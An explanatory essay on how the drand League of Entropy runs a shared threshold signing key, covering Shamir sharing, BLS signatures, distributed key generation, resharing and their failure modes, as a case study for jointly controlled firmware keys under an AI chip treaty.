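# The drand League of Entropy and what it shows about shared signing keys for an AI chip treaty

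## How several organizations can hold one signing key

A shared signing key is a cryptographic key held in pieces by several organizations, so that a fixed minimum number of them must cooperate to sign with it. Writers on AI governance have considered using such keys, or something close to them, to control the firmware of AI chips. Firmware is the low-level software that runs a device, and the company that designs a chip usually has the authority to sign its updates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats that authority as a problem between states because the designer could abuse it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a tamper-proof security processor to AI chips and leaves open who would set its rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications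 of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider both consensus and supermajorities as ways for states to approve a change. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the chip counts valid signatures from separate signers and accepts an update once it has enough. States could get much the same effect from one key that they hold jointly, but mathematics only partly settles whether states that distrust one another could keep such a key working year after year.

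The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and foundations in several countries, has a long public record of running a shared signing key. Since 2019 it has run drand, a public source of random numbers. Each number comes from a signature under a key that no single member holds. drand's *Join us as a partner!* puts the membership at 15 independent organizations. According to *Randomness beacons in theory and practice* (Bonneau, 2025), the network had 20 nodes (servers that each hold one piece of the key) in March 2025, and 11 of them had to cooperate to produce each number. The members have had to create a key together, share it with new members, cope with faults and keep enough servers running to sign every 30 seconds. However, they are not rival states, and nothing they sign could disable anyone's computers.

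### Keys and signatures

A digital signature scheme uses two keys. The private key is a large secret number. The user computes the public key from it and can share the public key with anyone, because computing the private key from the public one is infeasible. To sign a message, the user runs a calculation on the message and the private key, which produces a short string of bytes called the signature. A verifier, meaning any program or device that checks signatures, runs another calculation on the message, the signature and the public key to determine whether the signature is valid. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the message.

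A valid signature shows only that somebody with the private key signed, so a thief who copies the key can sign anything in the owner's name without any verifier noticing. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), a report for the US standards institute NIST, lists several ways attackers can obtain keys. Software bugs such as Heartbleed let them read keys from a server's memory, and a device's running time or power consumption can reveal its key to someone who measures it. Keys can also be lost, and if the only copy is lost, nobody can sign. The owner can guard against this by making more copies, but each copy gives thieves another chance to steal the key.

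### What a randomness beacon is for

drand puts signatures to an unusual use. It is a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a fresh random value at fixed intervals in a form that anyone can check. Michael Rabin formalized the idea in 1983. The uses that Choi (2025), in *Distributed Randomness in Adversarial Settings*, collects include lotteries, electronic voting and the choice of which participant in a blockchain leads the next step; Bonneau adds the sampling of ballots for election audits. In all of these, people who do not trust the organizer want assurance that nobody picked the outcome. Raikwar and Gligoroski (2022), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), set four requirements. Nobody should be able to predict a future value, bias it, or prevent it from appearing, and any outsider should be able to verify it.

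A single operator can run a beacon, as NIST does, but users then have to trust that operator because they cannot detect cheating by inspecting the numbers. In their *SoK*, Choi, Manoj and Bonneau describe a dishonest beacon that encrypts a counter under a secret key. The operator knows every value in advance, but outsiders cannot distinguish the output from true randomness. Raikwar and Gligoroski write that centralized beacons lost much public trust after the exposure of a backdoor in a random number generator that the US National Security Agency had designed.

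Generating a random number jointly is difficult because the last party to act can influence the result. Suppose three members each announce a random number and publish the sum. The last to announce already knows the other two numbers and can choose a third that produces any total. The members can prevent this by first committing to their numbers in a sealed form that they cannot change. But the last member to reveal a number still learns the total before the others and can withhold the number if the total is unwelcome, which the others cannot distinguish from a server crash.

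drand's members avoid the problem by contributing no new numbers at all. In each round, as drand terms one numbered output, they jointly sign a message that none of them can choose, and the signature supplies the randomness. Everything then rests on the shared key.

### Splitting a secret into shares

In 1979, Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently found ways to split a secret. drand uses Shamir's method, which relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

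A small example works in arithmetic modulo 13, where one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 13. Let the secret be 5. A dealer picks a slope at random, say 3, and writes down the line f(x) = 5 + 3x, whose height at x = 0 is the secret. One member receives f(1) = 8, another f(2) = 11, and a third f(3) = 14, which is 1 modulo 13. The numbers 8, 11 and 1 are the shares. Members 1 and 2 can recover the secret by following the line back to x = 0:

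2 × 8 − 11 = 5

Members 2 and 3 need different multipliers. They compute 3 × 11 − 2 × 1 = 31, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 13.

A member acting alone learns nothing about the secret. Member 1 knows that the line has height 8 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8; if it were 1, the slope would be 7; and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the 13 candidates. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, the 13 candidates remain equally likely. No amount of computing power can change that, whereas most cryptography could be broken by a fast enough computer.

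To require t members out of n, the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree t − 1. The secret s is again its value at x = 0, and the dealer picks the other coefficients at random. Any t points determine the polynomial, while t − 1 points leave every value of s possible. The number t is the threshold. To recover s, a group of t members multiplies each share sᵢ by a coefficient λᵢ and adds the results:

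s = Σ λᵢsᵢ, where λᵢ is the product of j/(j − i) over the other members j of the group

The coefficients depend only on who is in the group, so they are not secret. For members 1 and 2, the formula gives 2/(2 − 1) = 2 and 1/(1 − 2) = −1, the multipliers in the example. drand's members work modulo a prime so large that each share takes up 32 bytes.

The dealer in the example knows the secret, which would defeat the purpose among parties who distrust one another. drand's members instead create their shares through distributed key generation, in which nobody ever holds the whole key. When the membership changes, they can issue new shares of the same key to the new group.

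### Signing with the pieces

Secret sharing on its own protects a key only while nobody uses it. Ordinary signing software needs the whole key, so the members would have to combine their shares on one machine, and whoever controlled that machine could keep a copy. In a threshold signature scheme, each member uses its own share to compute a partial signature and sends out only that.

drand uses BLS signatures, which take their name from the cryptographers Boneh, Lynn and Shacham. drand's *Cryptography* sets out the steps. The calculations take place in a group, a collection of elements that one can multiply together; here the elements are points on an elliptic curve. A public hash function H turns any message m into an element H(m) of the group. The signature under the private key s is H(m)^s, meaning s copies of H(m) multiplied together. Anyone can compute H(m), but nobody knows a practical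 way to work out s from H(m)^s.

Member i, who has only the share sᵢ, computes the partial signature H(m)^(sᵢ). Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the partial signatures combine with the same coefficients as before, now in the exponent. With the shares 8 and 11:

(H(m)^8)^2 × (H(m)^11)^(−1) = H(m)^(2×8 − 11) = H(m)^5

The result is the same signature the key 5 would have produced, and nobody had to assemble the key. For any threshold, multiplying the terms (H(m)^(sᵢ))^(λᵢ) together gives H(m)^(Σ λᵢsᵢ), which equals H(m)^s.

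Small numbers can illustrate this. In multiplication modulo 53, the powers of 16 repeat after 13 steps, so they form a group of the right size for the example. Let H(m) be 16. Member 1 sends out the partial signature 16^8 = 42, and member 2 sends out 16^11 = 47. Anyone can then compute 42^2 × 47^(−1) = 24, which equals 16^5. Members 2 and 3, whose partial signatures are 47 and 16, also get 24, from 47^3 × 16^(−2). In a group this small, an eavesdropper could find the share 8 from the number 42 by trying every possibility, but drand's group is too large for that.

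BLS keys are easier to split among several holders than keys in some older schemes. In RSA, the share holders do not know the size of the group they are working in, and Brandão and colleagues explain that this complicates the combination whenever the threshold is below n. The size of a BLS group is a public prime number, so every participant can calculate the λᵢ directly.

Checking the signature takes one more tool, a pairing. This is a function e that takes an element from each of two groups and returns an element of a third, in such a way that exponents multiply: e(P^a, Q^b) = e(P, Q)^(ab). The public key is X = g^s, where g is a fixed, public element of the second group. Given a signature σ, the verifier tests whether

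e(H(m), X) = e(σ, g)

If σ is H(m)^s, both sides equal e(H(m), g)^s and the test succeeds. The verifier then knows that σ and X were computed with the same exponent, but doesn't learn its value.

Nodes apply the same test to partial signatures. Each share has a public counterpart g^(sᵢ), which anyone can derive from values that the members publish during key generation, so a node can reject a bad partial signature before combining the rest. Without that check, one corrupt member could ruin the output by sending an invalid one. Combining requires no secret, so an outsider with t valid partial signatures can also do it.

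### Why the signature can serve as a random number

Each message has exactly one valid BLS signature under a given public key. ECDSA, another common scheme, lacks this property because the signer picks a fresh random number for each signature, so one message can have a vast number of valid signatures. The operator of an ECDSA beacon could privately produce thousands of them and publish the one that gave the most convenient result. BLS signers have no such choice, and any group of t members produces the same signature.

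drand's nodes run the finished signature through an ordinary hash function and publish the outcome as the round's random value. Before t partial signatures exist, no outsider can compute it. Afterwards anyone can check it against the public key.

On drand's original network, the message signed in each round combines the round number with the previous round's signature, so the values form a chain. A newer, unchained mode signs only the round number. Anyone can therefore work out a future round's message before the network signs it, which makes timelock encryption possible. A sender can encrypt a file so that it becomes readable only when the network signs a particular future round. Romailler (2023), in *quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet*, announced an unchained network that produces a value every 3 seconds.

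The method adds no new randomness after key generation, so anyone who obtains t shares can compute every future value for as long as the key remains in use. Choi and colleagues add that such a compromise may go undetected. The thief still cannot alter the values, because the members do not choose what they sign. According to Bonneau, a dishonest majority can only predict the values or stall. If the group could choose its messages, t corrupt members could put a valid signature on anything they liked.

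### Forgery and halting

Forging a signature takes t corrupted members, or one thief with t stolen shares. A group that holds t − 1 shares is no closer to the key than a stranger is. Halting the group takes absences. If a members are missing, n − a remain, and they can sign as long as n − a is at least t. Signing therefore stops when the number missing reaches

n − t + 1

Bonneau's slides put the number of missing members that stops signing at n − t, which is one too few, because the t members left can still sign. Brandão and colleagues describe the same boundary by what a k-of-n key can survive: it stays secret with k − 1 members compromised, and stays available with at best n − k absent. The arithmetic is the same whether a member is missing because its disk broke or because it refuses to sign.

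In a group of 22 members with a threshold of 12, forging a signature takes 12 corrupted members and halting signing takes 11 absent ones. At any threshold, these two numbers add up to one more than the size of the group, so raising the threshold by one means that forgery takes one more corrupted member and a halt takes one fewer absent member.

| Threshold, out of 22 | Corrupted members needed to forge | Absent members needed to halt |
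|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 15 |
| 12 | 12 | 11 |
| 16 | 16 | 7 |
| 20 | 20 | 3 |
| 22 | 22 | 1 |

In the bottom row, every member has a veto, and the key is lost if any member permanently loses its share. Brandão and colleagues warn against assuming that a higher threshold directly means higher security, and a rough calculation supports this. If each of the 22 members is offline 5% of the time, independently of the others, a group with a threshold of 12 would be unable to sign about two billionths of the time. With a threshold of 20, it would be unable to sign more than 9% of the time, which is too much for a service that has to sign every 30 seconds.

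Adding members while keeping the threshold fixed makes outages easier to survive, but it also gives a thief more members from whom to steal the same number of shares. drand's *Concepts* requires the threshold to exceed half the number of nodes, so it must be at least 12 for 22 nodes and at least 11 for 20. Any two groups large enough to sign must then have members in common, at least two when the threshold is 12 of 22. The membership therefore cannot split into two separate groups that each sign their own version.

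Everyone notices a halt, and a beacon can recover from one. When drand's network stalls, the nodes keep rebroadcasting their partial signatures for the missing round. Once enough nodes are back, they produce the overdue rounds as fast as they can until they are back on schedule. A theft of t shares, however, may leave no sign, and bringing servers back online does not undo it. This is a reason to favor a higher threshold than the outage figures alone would suggest, at least where users can tolerate occasional interruptions.

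All of these numbers are based on the assumption that members fail independently. If 12 of the 22 run the same software with the same flaw, an attacker may need to find only that flaw to get 12 shares, and one faulty update could take all the nodes offline together. Brandão and colleagues therefore consider it important that nodes differ, for instance in operating system and vendor. Choi cites the 2022 theft of $625 million from Ronin, a network serving the game Axie Infinity, as a case in which the assumption of an honest majority failed in practice.

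### What a verifier sees

A program that checks drand's output stores one public key and a few facts about the network, such as the interval between rounds and the time of the first round. This information stays the same when the membership changes, so developers can build it into their applications. The program receives one signature per round, which is 96 bytes long in the original format and 48 in a later one, however many members there are.

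The final signature does not record who signed. Each partial signature carries its sender's index, but the combined signature leaves it out. Any t members produce the same signature for a given message, so no one can later work out from the signature which members took part. A verifier also cannot tell from the signature that a group produced it.

Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, call schemes with this property private and contrast them with accountable ones, in which the signature identifies every signer. Which is better depends on the use. A company that splits a web server's key among several machines would rather not show attackers how many machines they have to break into. A bank that requires three of its five executives to approve a transfer wants to know which three approved a fraudulent one. The simplest accountable method gives each member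 a separate key and has the verifier count valid signatures, but the signatures grow with the threshold and the public key has to list every member. Boneh and Komlo also construct a hybrid, in which the public can learn nothing about the signers from a signature but the holder of a special tracing key can identify them. drand's signatures can't be traced this way, so members who wanted to know afterwards which of them had signed a given round would have to keep the partial signatures.

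## The first shared keys, 2019 to 2020

drand came out of research on how large numbers of servers could produce public random numbers together. Ewa Syta started that research as a doctoral student at Yale. It continued at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, after one of Syta's supervisors, Bryan Ford, moved there in 2015. In 2017 Ford's laboratory, DEDIS, and its collaborators published RandHerd, a design that could scale to thousands of servers but was awkward to run. Ford and Gailly (2020), in *Distributed Randomness*, explain that the procedure for replacing a failed leader was hard to implement, and that the tree of connections between servers was hard to maintain when some of them failed.

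Nicolas Gailly, then a doctoral student at DEDIS, wanted something simpler. According to Cloudflare's *Background*, he began coding drand in September 2017 with help from a colleague, Philipp Jovanovic. Once the members of a drand network have created their shared key, they can sign each round without a leader or a tree of connections. In Protocol Labs' *Announcing the League of Entropy Mainnet Upgrade*, Gailly recalls drand as "a fun project to implement and play with".

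### The experimental network of 2019

The League of Entropy announced itself on 17 June 2019. Its founders were EPFL, the University of Chile, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, the security firm Kudelski Security, and Protocol Labs, which develops the file-storage blockchain Filecoin. Cloudflare's *League of Entropy* (2019) gives the number of beacons as eight. EPFL's list (2019) also has eight entries: the five organizations plus Gailly, Jovanovic and another EPFL researcher, Ludovic Barman.

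Kudelski Security's *drand and the League of Entropy is LIVE* (2019) gives the threshold as n − 2, which would have been six with eight nodes. The network would then have stopped if three nodes were offline. Three of the eight names are EPFL and its two researchers, so if each ran one node, trouble at a single university could have halted the network.

The network produced a value every 60 seconds. Kudelski Security's post includes round 18,690 as an example, so the network had been running for almost 13 days before the announcement. In the notes that accompanied the software, drand's developers called it experimental, said no third party had audited it, and told readers not to use it for anything security-critical.

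### The restart of July 2020

In spring 2020 a team at Protocol Labs set out to turn the experiment into a production service. The changes that drand (2020) announced included an audit by the security firm Sigma Prime, a testnet for trying out new versions, and a different elliptic curve. The developers replaced the 2019 network's curve, BN256, with BLS12-381 for better security and compatibility with Filecoin and Ethereum 2.0. A public key is a point on one particular curve, so the change required a new key.

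The League rehearsed on the testnet first. On 16 July it tried to expand the testnet to 11 nodes, but drand (2020) reported that two members "had issues" and that nine nodes were working at the end. Four days later the operators released some members from the testnet to move to mainnet. They expected nine nodes to remain, but drand (2020) reported eight.

The operators posted timestamped updates during the relaunch, which drand (2020) preserves. On 21 July Protocol Labs shut down its node on the old network. At 13:58 UTC the next day the operators announced that the new network would have nine nodes and a threshold of five. They started key generation at 14:43 and reported success at 15:24. Protocol Labs dates the ceremony to 21 July, but according to the updates, only the shutdown happened that day.

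| | June 2019 | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 8 | 9 |
| Threshold | 6 | 5 |
| Corrupted nodes needed to forge | 6 | 5 |
| Absent nodes needed to halt | 3 | 5 |
| Time between rounds | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |

The new threshold made the key slightly easier to steal but the network much harder to stop. That suited Filecoin, which became the first production user. Filecoin uses drand's values to decide which participant may publish the next block of its blockchain, so a halt at drand would hold up Filecoin too.

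The League's August announcement named 14 members, but several of them did not yet hold a share of the key. Two of the 14, cLabs and PTisp, were still waiting to join the testnet on 29 July, and drand's *League of Entropy* (2020) records that the ceremony to admit them failed. Three nodes, from C4DT (EPFL's Center for Digital Trust), DEDIS and the company Tierion, were due to join mainnet in September. According to drand's *Mainnet Q3/2020 onboarding ceremony* (2020), C4DT and DEDIS joined, but a fault kept Tierion out.

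Some organizations also ran more than one node, so a threshold of five nodes did not guarantee that five organizations would have to cooperate. Protocol Labs had two nodes at the relaunch and added a third in September. In the League of Entropy's August press release (2020), a Kudelski Security executive said the firm provided three sources of randomness. If those were three of the nine nodes in July, Kudelski Security and Protocol Labs together held five shares, which was enough to compute every future value.

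### How the members made a key

Each node begins a ceremony with an ordinary key pair of its own, which it uses to sign its messages and receive encrypted ones. According to drand's *Deployment guide*, the leader (the guide's term is coordinator) enters a command that sets the number of nodes, the threshold and the time between rounds. The other operators enter the leader's address and a shared password, and their nodes send the leader their public keys. The leader's node compiles these keys into a group file and sends it to everyone. From then on, all nodes have the same role.

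They follow a protocol by the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, in which every member does what the single dealer did in Shamir's scheme. Each picks a random polynomial of degree t − 1 and sends every other member an encrypted share of it. With three members, a threshold of two and arithmetic modulo 13, the shares might look like this:

| Dealer | Line | Share for member 1 | Share for member 2 | Share for member 3 |
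|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 7 + 4x | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Member 2 | 2 + 5x | 7 | 12 | 4 |
| Member 3 | 9 + 7x | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Sum modulo 13 | 5 + 3x | 8 | 11 | 1 |

The bottom row is the line from the earlier example, with the same secret (5) and shares, but this time nobody chose it. Each member adds up the numbers in its own column to get its share of the joint key.

A dishonest dealer could send out shares that do not lie on one line, and the members would end up with shares that do not fit together. To prevent this, each dealer also broadcasts a commitment to every coefficient a of its polynomial, namely the value g^a. Anyone can then test a share without learning the coefficients. If the commitments are A₀, A₁ and so on, member i checks whether

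g^(share) = A₀ × A₁^i × A₂^(i²) × …, with one factor for each coefficient

In this example, g = 44 and multiplication is modulo 53. Member 1, whose line is 7 + 4x, publishes 44^7 = 16 and 44^4 = 42. Member 2 has received the share 2 from member 1. It computes 44^2 = 28 from the share and 16 × 42^2 = 28 from the commitments, so the share is good. If member 1 had sent 3 instead, member 2 would have computed 44^3 = 13 from the share, and the check would have failed because 13 does not equal 28.

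After the dealing, every node broadcasts a verdict on each share it should have received. drand's nodes treat a share as invalid until its recipient confirms it, so a dealer cannot pass by sending nothing. If a recipient complains, the dealer must publish the disputed share unencrypted, and all the nodes check it against the commitments. A false complaint therefore exposes only a share the complainer already had. If the dealer fails to answer or publishes a wrong share, the nodes leave its polynomial out of the sum.

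The members compute the public key by multiplying the accepted dealers' commitments to their constant terms. Modulo 53, the commitments in the example are 44^7 = 16, 44^2 = 28 and 44^9 = 24, and their product is 46. This equals 44^5, so 46 is the public key for the secret 5, which no one has seen.

To find the secret, member 1 would need the sum of the other two members' constants, and its one point on each of their lines reveals nothing about those constants. The commitments do reveal g^s, which determines s, but computing s from g^s is infeasible in a group as large as drand's. The joint key's security therefore depends on the difficulty of that calculation, unlike the security of a secret protected by Shamir's scheme alone.

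The League's exotic sources of randomness mattered during key generation. According to Davidson's *Inside the Entropy*, Cloudflare's node used a wall of lava lamps for this step. A poor source at one member does little harm there, because the members' numbers are added together and one unpredictable number makes the whole sum unpredictable. Cloudflare's announcement presented the members' sources, which included the lamps and measurements of Chilean earthquakes, as inputs to the values published every minute, but those values depend only on the key and the messages that the nodes sign.

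### What the protocol takes for granted

Pedersen's protocol is secure only under certain conditions, and drand's *Security Model* is frank about how far the network meets them.

One condition is that every message between working nodes arrives within a known time. drand enforces this with timeouts. In the developers' example, nodes have 30 seconds to deal their shares, 30 more to respond, and then a further period to answer complaints. The other nodes can't distinguish a node whose messages arrive too late from one that refused to send them, and they may finish without it. Someone who could block a member's connection for a minute or two could therefore keep that member from getting a share. drand relies on the operators to read the list of nodes that finished and decide whether to run the ceremony again. The testnet failures in July 2020 show that operators need to check this list, although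 the League did not say whether late messages had caused the failures.

The members also have to trust the leader to list their public keys honestly. A dishonest leader could enter its own keys under other members' names and receive the shares meant for them. With five such entries out of nine, it would hold the entire joint key. The shared password doesn't prevent this, because the leader knows it too. Members can protect themselves by exchanging public keys through another channel and comparing them with the group file before dealing any shares. But drand's default is to trust the leader on first contact. That may be reasonable among partners who have worked together for a year, but rivals would have to make the comparison compulsory.

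Malicious nodes must also make up less than half of the group. An attacker that controls a threshold of nodes during key generation receives enough shares to reconstruct every honest member's polynomial, so it knows the private key from the beginning. The relaunch provides little evidence about how the protocol performs when members act in bad faith, because all nine nodes belonged to organizations that wanted the network to work.

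### How a group can finish with two keys

Pedersen's protocol also requires a reliable broadcast channel, which guarantees that a message sent to all members reaches each of them in the same form. drand's developers acknowledge that the network does not strictly provide one. Their launch announcement lists a new broadcast channel for "more robust set-up ceremonies", but the announcement covers both the July version and an August upgrade, so the channel may have been added too late for the July ceremony.

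Without reliable broadcast, one dishonest dealer can divide the group, which drand's developers call a split. Suppose eight of nine members are honest and their secrets add to S. The ninth sends four of them shares of a polynomial with the secret a, and sends the other four shares of a different polynomial with the secret b. Members in each half find that their shares match the commitments they received, so nobody complains. One half ends up with the public key g^(S + a) and the other with g^(S + b).

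If key generation leaves two halves of the group with different public keys, the mismatch should be noticeable in two ways. First, each node publishes the public key it has computed, so anyone can compare them. Second, when the nodes start signing, each half rejects the other's partial signatures as invalid. With four honest nodes in each half and a threshold of five, neither half can complete a round.

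That last safeguard works only if the dishonest member stays silent. It knows both of its polynomials and the shares that the honest members sent it, so it can compute a valid share for each half. It could then send each half a fifth partial signature and keep two chains running under different keys. Someone who compared all nine published keys would still see the split. The developers consider it enough to find the same key at a threshold of nodes, but the dishonest member could report one half's key and bring the matching reports to the threshold of five.

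A better broadcast method would fix this problem. The developers suggest having honest nodes relay one another's messages, so that they would notice if a dealer had sent out two versions of the same polynomial. Until then, the developers rely on the nodes restarting any ceremony that goes wrong, which is practical because key generation is rare.

### Why a biased key is still safe for signing

In Pedersen's protocol, some members can influence which key the group generates, even when every member receives the same messages. *Scalable Multi-domain Trust Infrastructures for Segmented Networks* describes this weakness, which the cryptographer Rosario Gennaro and colleagues found.

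According to the 2023 paper, misbehaving members first look at what the others have contributed, then use complaints to get a dealer disqualified. An honest dealer can answer a complaint, so the attack works best when the dealer is an accomplice who deliberately doesn't answer.

Suppose member 3 in the small example is the accomplice. The public key is 46 with its contribution and 16 × 28 = 24 modulo 53 without it. The attackers can work out both keys before deciding whether to complain. If they want a key whose last binary digit is 0, each of the two keys has a 1 in 2 chance of qualifying, so they have a 3 in 4 chance overall. A member who deals last can improve these odds by trying many polynomials against the commitments the others have already published.

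Choosing among public keys does not reveal any of the private keys, though. Let s be the sum of the honest members' secrets and b the attackers' own contribution, which they know. The joint key is s + b. If the attackers could forge a signature under it, they could also compute

H(m)^(s + b) × H(m)^(−b) = H(m)^s

This is a forgery under s, a random key they had no part in choosing. Steering the joint key therefore makes forgery no easier than it is for ordinary BLS signatures.

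drand's security model describes the safety of Pedersen's protocol for BLS as something that experts believe but have not strictly proven. Gurkan, Jovanovic and colleagues, in *Aggregatable Distributed Key Generation*, have since supplied a proof, which turns on this ability to convert a signature under one key into a signature under a related one. The proof does not extend to Schnorr signatures, another common type, so a group that preferred those would need a separate argument. It also assumes that a broadcast reaches every member, so it offers no protection against a split.

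### Discarding the 2019 key

The restart interrupted the League's service for about a day. Protocol Labs began taking down its old node at 13:46 UTC on 21 July, and its first new access point was working at 15:40 the next day. Round numbering started over, and anyone who had stored the 2019 public key had to replace it. Few people can have minded, since the network had no production users and carried a standing warning against relying on it. Restarting let the League change the curve, the software, the membership and the threshold all at once, and no departing member had to hand anything over.

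Discarding a key does not disable it. Unless the 2019 members deleted their shares, any six of the eight could still produce valid signatures, and a verifier that held the old public key would accept them. This hardly matters for a retired source of random numbers. But if the key had authorized firmware, every chip that had not switched to the new key would still accept firmware signed with the old shares.

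The League could also tolerate weaknesses in key generation because it could start again. If a ceremony shut out a member, split the group or turned out to have had a dishonest leader, the League could discard the result and repeat the ceremony, as long as nobody had begun to use the key. Once Filecoin adopted drand, a new key would have required a change to every program that checked drand's values for Filecoin. So when C4DT and DEDIS joined in September 2020, the League gave them shares of the existing key.

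## Changing the members while keeping the key, 2020 to 2022

C4DT and DEDIS received their shares through resharing, a protocol that gives a new or changed set of members fresh shares of the same private key. Each old member treats its own share as a secret and splits it among the new members. Rebuilding the key on one machine and splitting it again would be simpler, but Wong, Wang and Wing reject that method in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems* because it would expose the whole key. *How to reshare a secret* (2024) tentatively traces resharing to a 1988 paper by Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson.

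### Splitting the shares again

In the running example, three members hold the shares 8, 11 and 1 of the secret 5, and any two of them can sign. Suppose member 3 leaves and a newcomer takes its place. Members 1 and 2 act as dealers. Member 1 picks a random line whose height at x = 0 is its own share, say 8 + 2x, and member 2 picks 11 + 7x. Each dealer then gives every other member of the new group one point on its line and keeps one for itself.

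| Dealer | Line | Piece for member 1 | Piece for member 2 | Piece for the newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 8 + 2x | 10 | 12 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 11 + 7x | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 × member 1's row − member 2's row, modulo 13 | 5 + 10x | 2 | 12 | 9 |

The multipliers 2 and −1 are the ones that recover the secret from the old shares 8 and 11. Member 1, for instance, computes 2 × 10 − 5 = 15, which is 2 modulo 13. The new shares are 2, 12 and 9. They lie on a line with a new slope but the same height at x = 0:

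2 × (8 + 2x) − (11 + 7x) = 5 − 3x, which is 5 + 10x modulo 13

Any two new shares therefore give the old secret. Members 1 and 2, for example, would get 2 × 2 − 12 = −8, which is 5 modulo 13. The newcomer has seen only one point on each dealer's line, so it knows nothing about the shares 8 and 11.

In general, old member i deals a polynomial rᵢ(x) that equals its share sᵢ at x = 0. New member j computes its share zⱼ from the pieces it received:

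zⱼ = Σ λᵢrᵢ(j)

The new shares encode the same secret as the old ones, because Σ λᵢrᵢ(0) = Σ λᵢsᵢ = s, where the sum runs over as many old members as the old threshold requires. The degree of the polynomials determines the new threshold, so a group can change its threshold in the same ceremony. If members 1 and 2 had used quadratic polynomials instead of linear ones, the new group would have needed three shares to sign.

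The signatures do not change either. For the message with H(m) = 16, members 1 and 2 now send 16^2 = 44 and 16^12 = 10 modulo 53. These combine to 44^2 × 10^(−1) = 24, the signature that the old shares produced.

All the new members have to use pieces from the same dealers. Suppose member 3 had also dealt before leaving, with the line 1 + 5x, and member 2 had combined the pieces from members 2 and 3. Member 2 would have computed 3 × 12 − 2 × 11 = 14, or 1 modulo 13, which is a valid point on a different line, 5 + 11x. Members 1 and 2 would then have combined their shares into 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 instead of 5. To prevent this, drand's nodes drop every dealer with an invalid piece, sort the rest by index number, and use only as many as the old threshold requires. The nodes still need to agree on which dealers to drop, so the lack of a reliable broadcast channel matters here as it does in key generation.

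A dealer could also cheat by splitting a number other than its share. If member 1 dealt 9 + 2x, its pieces would match its commitments and pass the check used in key generation. But the secret would become 2 × 9 − 11 = 7, and the group could no longer produce signatures that match its public key. Wong and colleagues found this gap in earlier protocols.

drand's new members close it with the old group's public commitments. In the example these are 44^5 = 46 and 44^3 = 13, from which anyone can compute the public counterpart of member 1's share: 46 × 13 = 15 modulo 53. Member 1's commitment to its constant term has to match. An honest member 1 publishes 44^8 = 15, while the false line would give 44^9 = 24.

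Drand's members check each dealer separately, so they know which one cheated. In Wong and colleagues' own protocol, the new holders can test the old holders' shares only as a set, and if the test fails, they must try another set. By their formula, a group of nine with a threshold of five, like drand's in July 2020, might have to restart 125 times.

### When too few old members remain

According to drand's security model, resharing works only if at least the old threshold of nodes in the old group and at least the new threshold of nodes in the new group are online and honest. Better software cannot remove the first requirement, because old members with fewer shares than the threshold, such as someone with only one of the shares 8, 11 and 1, have no information about the secret to pass on.

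A group that permanently loses n − t + 1 shares can no longer sign with its key, and every verifier that stores the public key must replace it.

Resharing early enough restores a group's safety margin. Suppose a group of 22 nodes with a threshold of 12 permanently loses four. The remaining 18 can lose six more and still sign. If they reshare with a threshold of 10, they can lose eight. If seven more nodes are lost before the group reshares, the remaining 11 can neither sign nor reshare.

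Any t old members can reshare the key to whomever they like, and the others have no mathematical way to stop them. A group can therefore remove a member without that member's help, but it cannot remove a bloc large enough to halt signing, because the members outside the bloc are too few to reshare. In a group of 22 with a threshold of 12, eleven members who refuse to sign can also prevent the other eleven from replacing them.

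The protocol also has no way to check whether a newcomer should be trusted with a share. If t newcomers were secretly working together, the old members would be giving them the key. At the NorthSec security conference in 2022, someone asked how the League would prevent such a takeover. The answer was that existing members vet applicants and that there is "no technical countermeasure" (drand, 2022). New operators also ran a node on the testnet before joining mainnet, but this is a better test of competence than of intentions.

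### Why old shares still work

Resharing gives members new shares but does nothing to the old ones. In the example, members 1 and 2 now hold the shares 2 and 12, but anyone with their previous shares can still compute

2 × 8 − 11 = 5

Member 3, who has left, needs only one accomplice to recover the key, because its share and member 2's old share also give 5. Old shares cannot be combined with new ones to recover it, though. Member 1's old share and member 2's new one give 2 × 8 − 12 = 4 instead of 5.

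Blockchain Commons' *Resharing Shares* describes the same problem in FROST, a threshold scheme for Schnorr signatures. Alice, Bob and Eve each hold a share of a key, and any two of them can sign. Alice and Bob replace Eve with Carol and are supposed to delete their old shares so that Eve's becomes useless. If Bob keeps his old share, he and Eve can still sign.

drand's security model may seem to rule this out, because it states that the new group's members do not accept partial signatures made from old shares. They do reject them. Each node checks an incoming partial signature against the public counterpart of the sender's current share. Member 2's public counterpart changes from 44^11 = 36 to 44^12 = 47, so a partial signature made with its old share fails the check. A removed member can therefore no longer contribute to the network's rounds.

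People who hold t shares from the same old set can still avoid this check by combining their partial signatures on their own computer, without sending anything to the network. The result is an ordinary valid signature, which a verifier will accept because the public key has not changed.

A removal is final only when fewer than t old shares survive, so the members have to delete at least n − t + 1 of them, including every copy. In a group of 22 with a threshold of 12, that means 11 shares. Either departing or remaining members can make these deletions, so if one member leaves with its share, 11 of the other 21 can make that share useless by deleting their old shares. If 12 members leave together and keep their shares, they have enough to sign with the key, and the ten who stay cannot prevent it.

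Each resharing leaves behind a set of old shares with its own threshold. The July 2020 set had nine shares, any five of which were enough to sign. If five survived, their holders could still sign for the network after it raised its threshold to 12 that December. Raising the threshold therefore makes a key more secure only once members have deleted enough old shares that too few remain to sign.

Members cannot prove to one another that they have deleted every copy of an old share. drand's *Deployment* instructions include a command that prints a node's share as text, which its operator could save anywhere. Operators also need to keep the old share for a while in case the ceremony fails. drand's *Getting Started* advises them to back up their key and group folders before network events, and the backup probably contains the share. The accompanying recommendations do not include destroying the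 backup after a ceremony succeeds.

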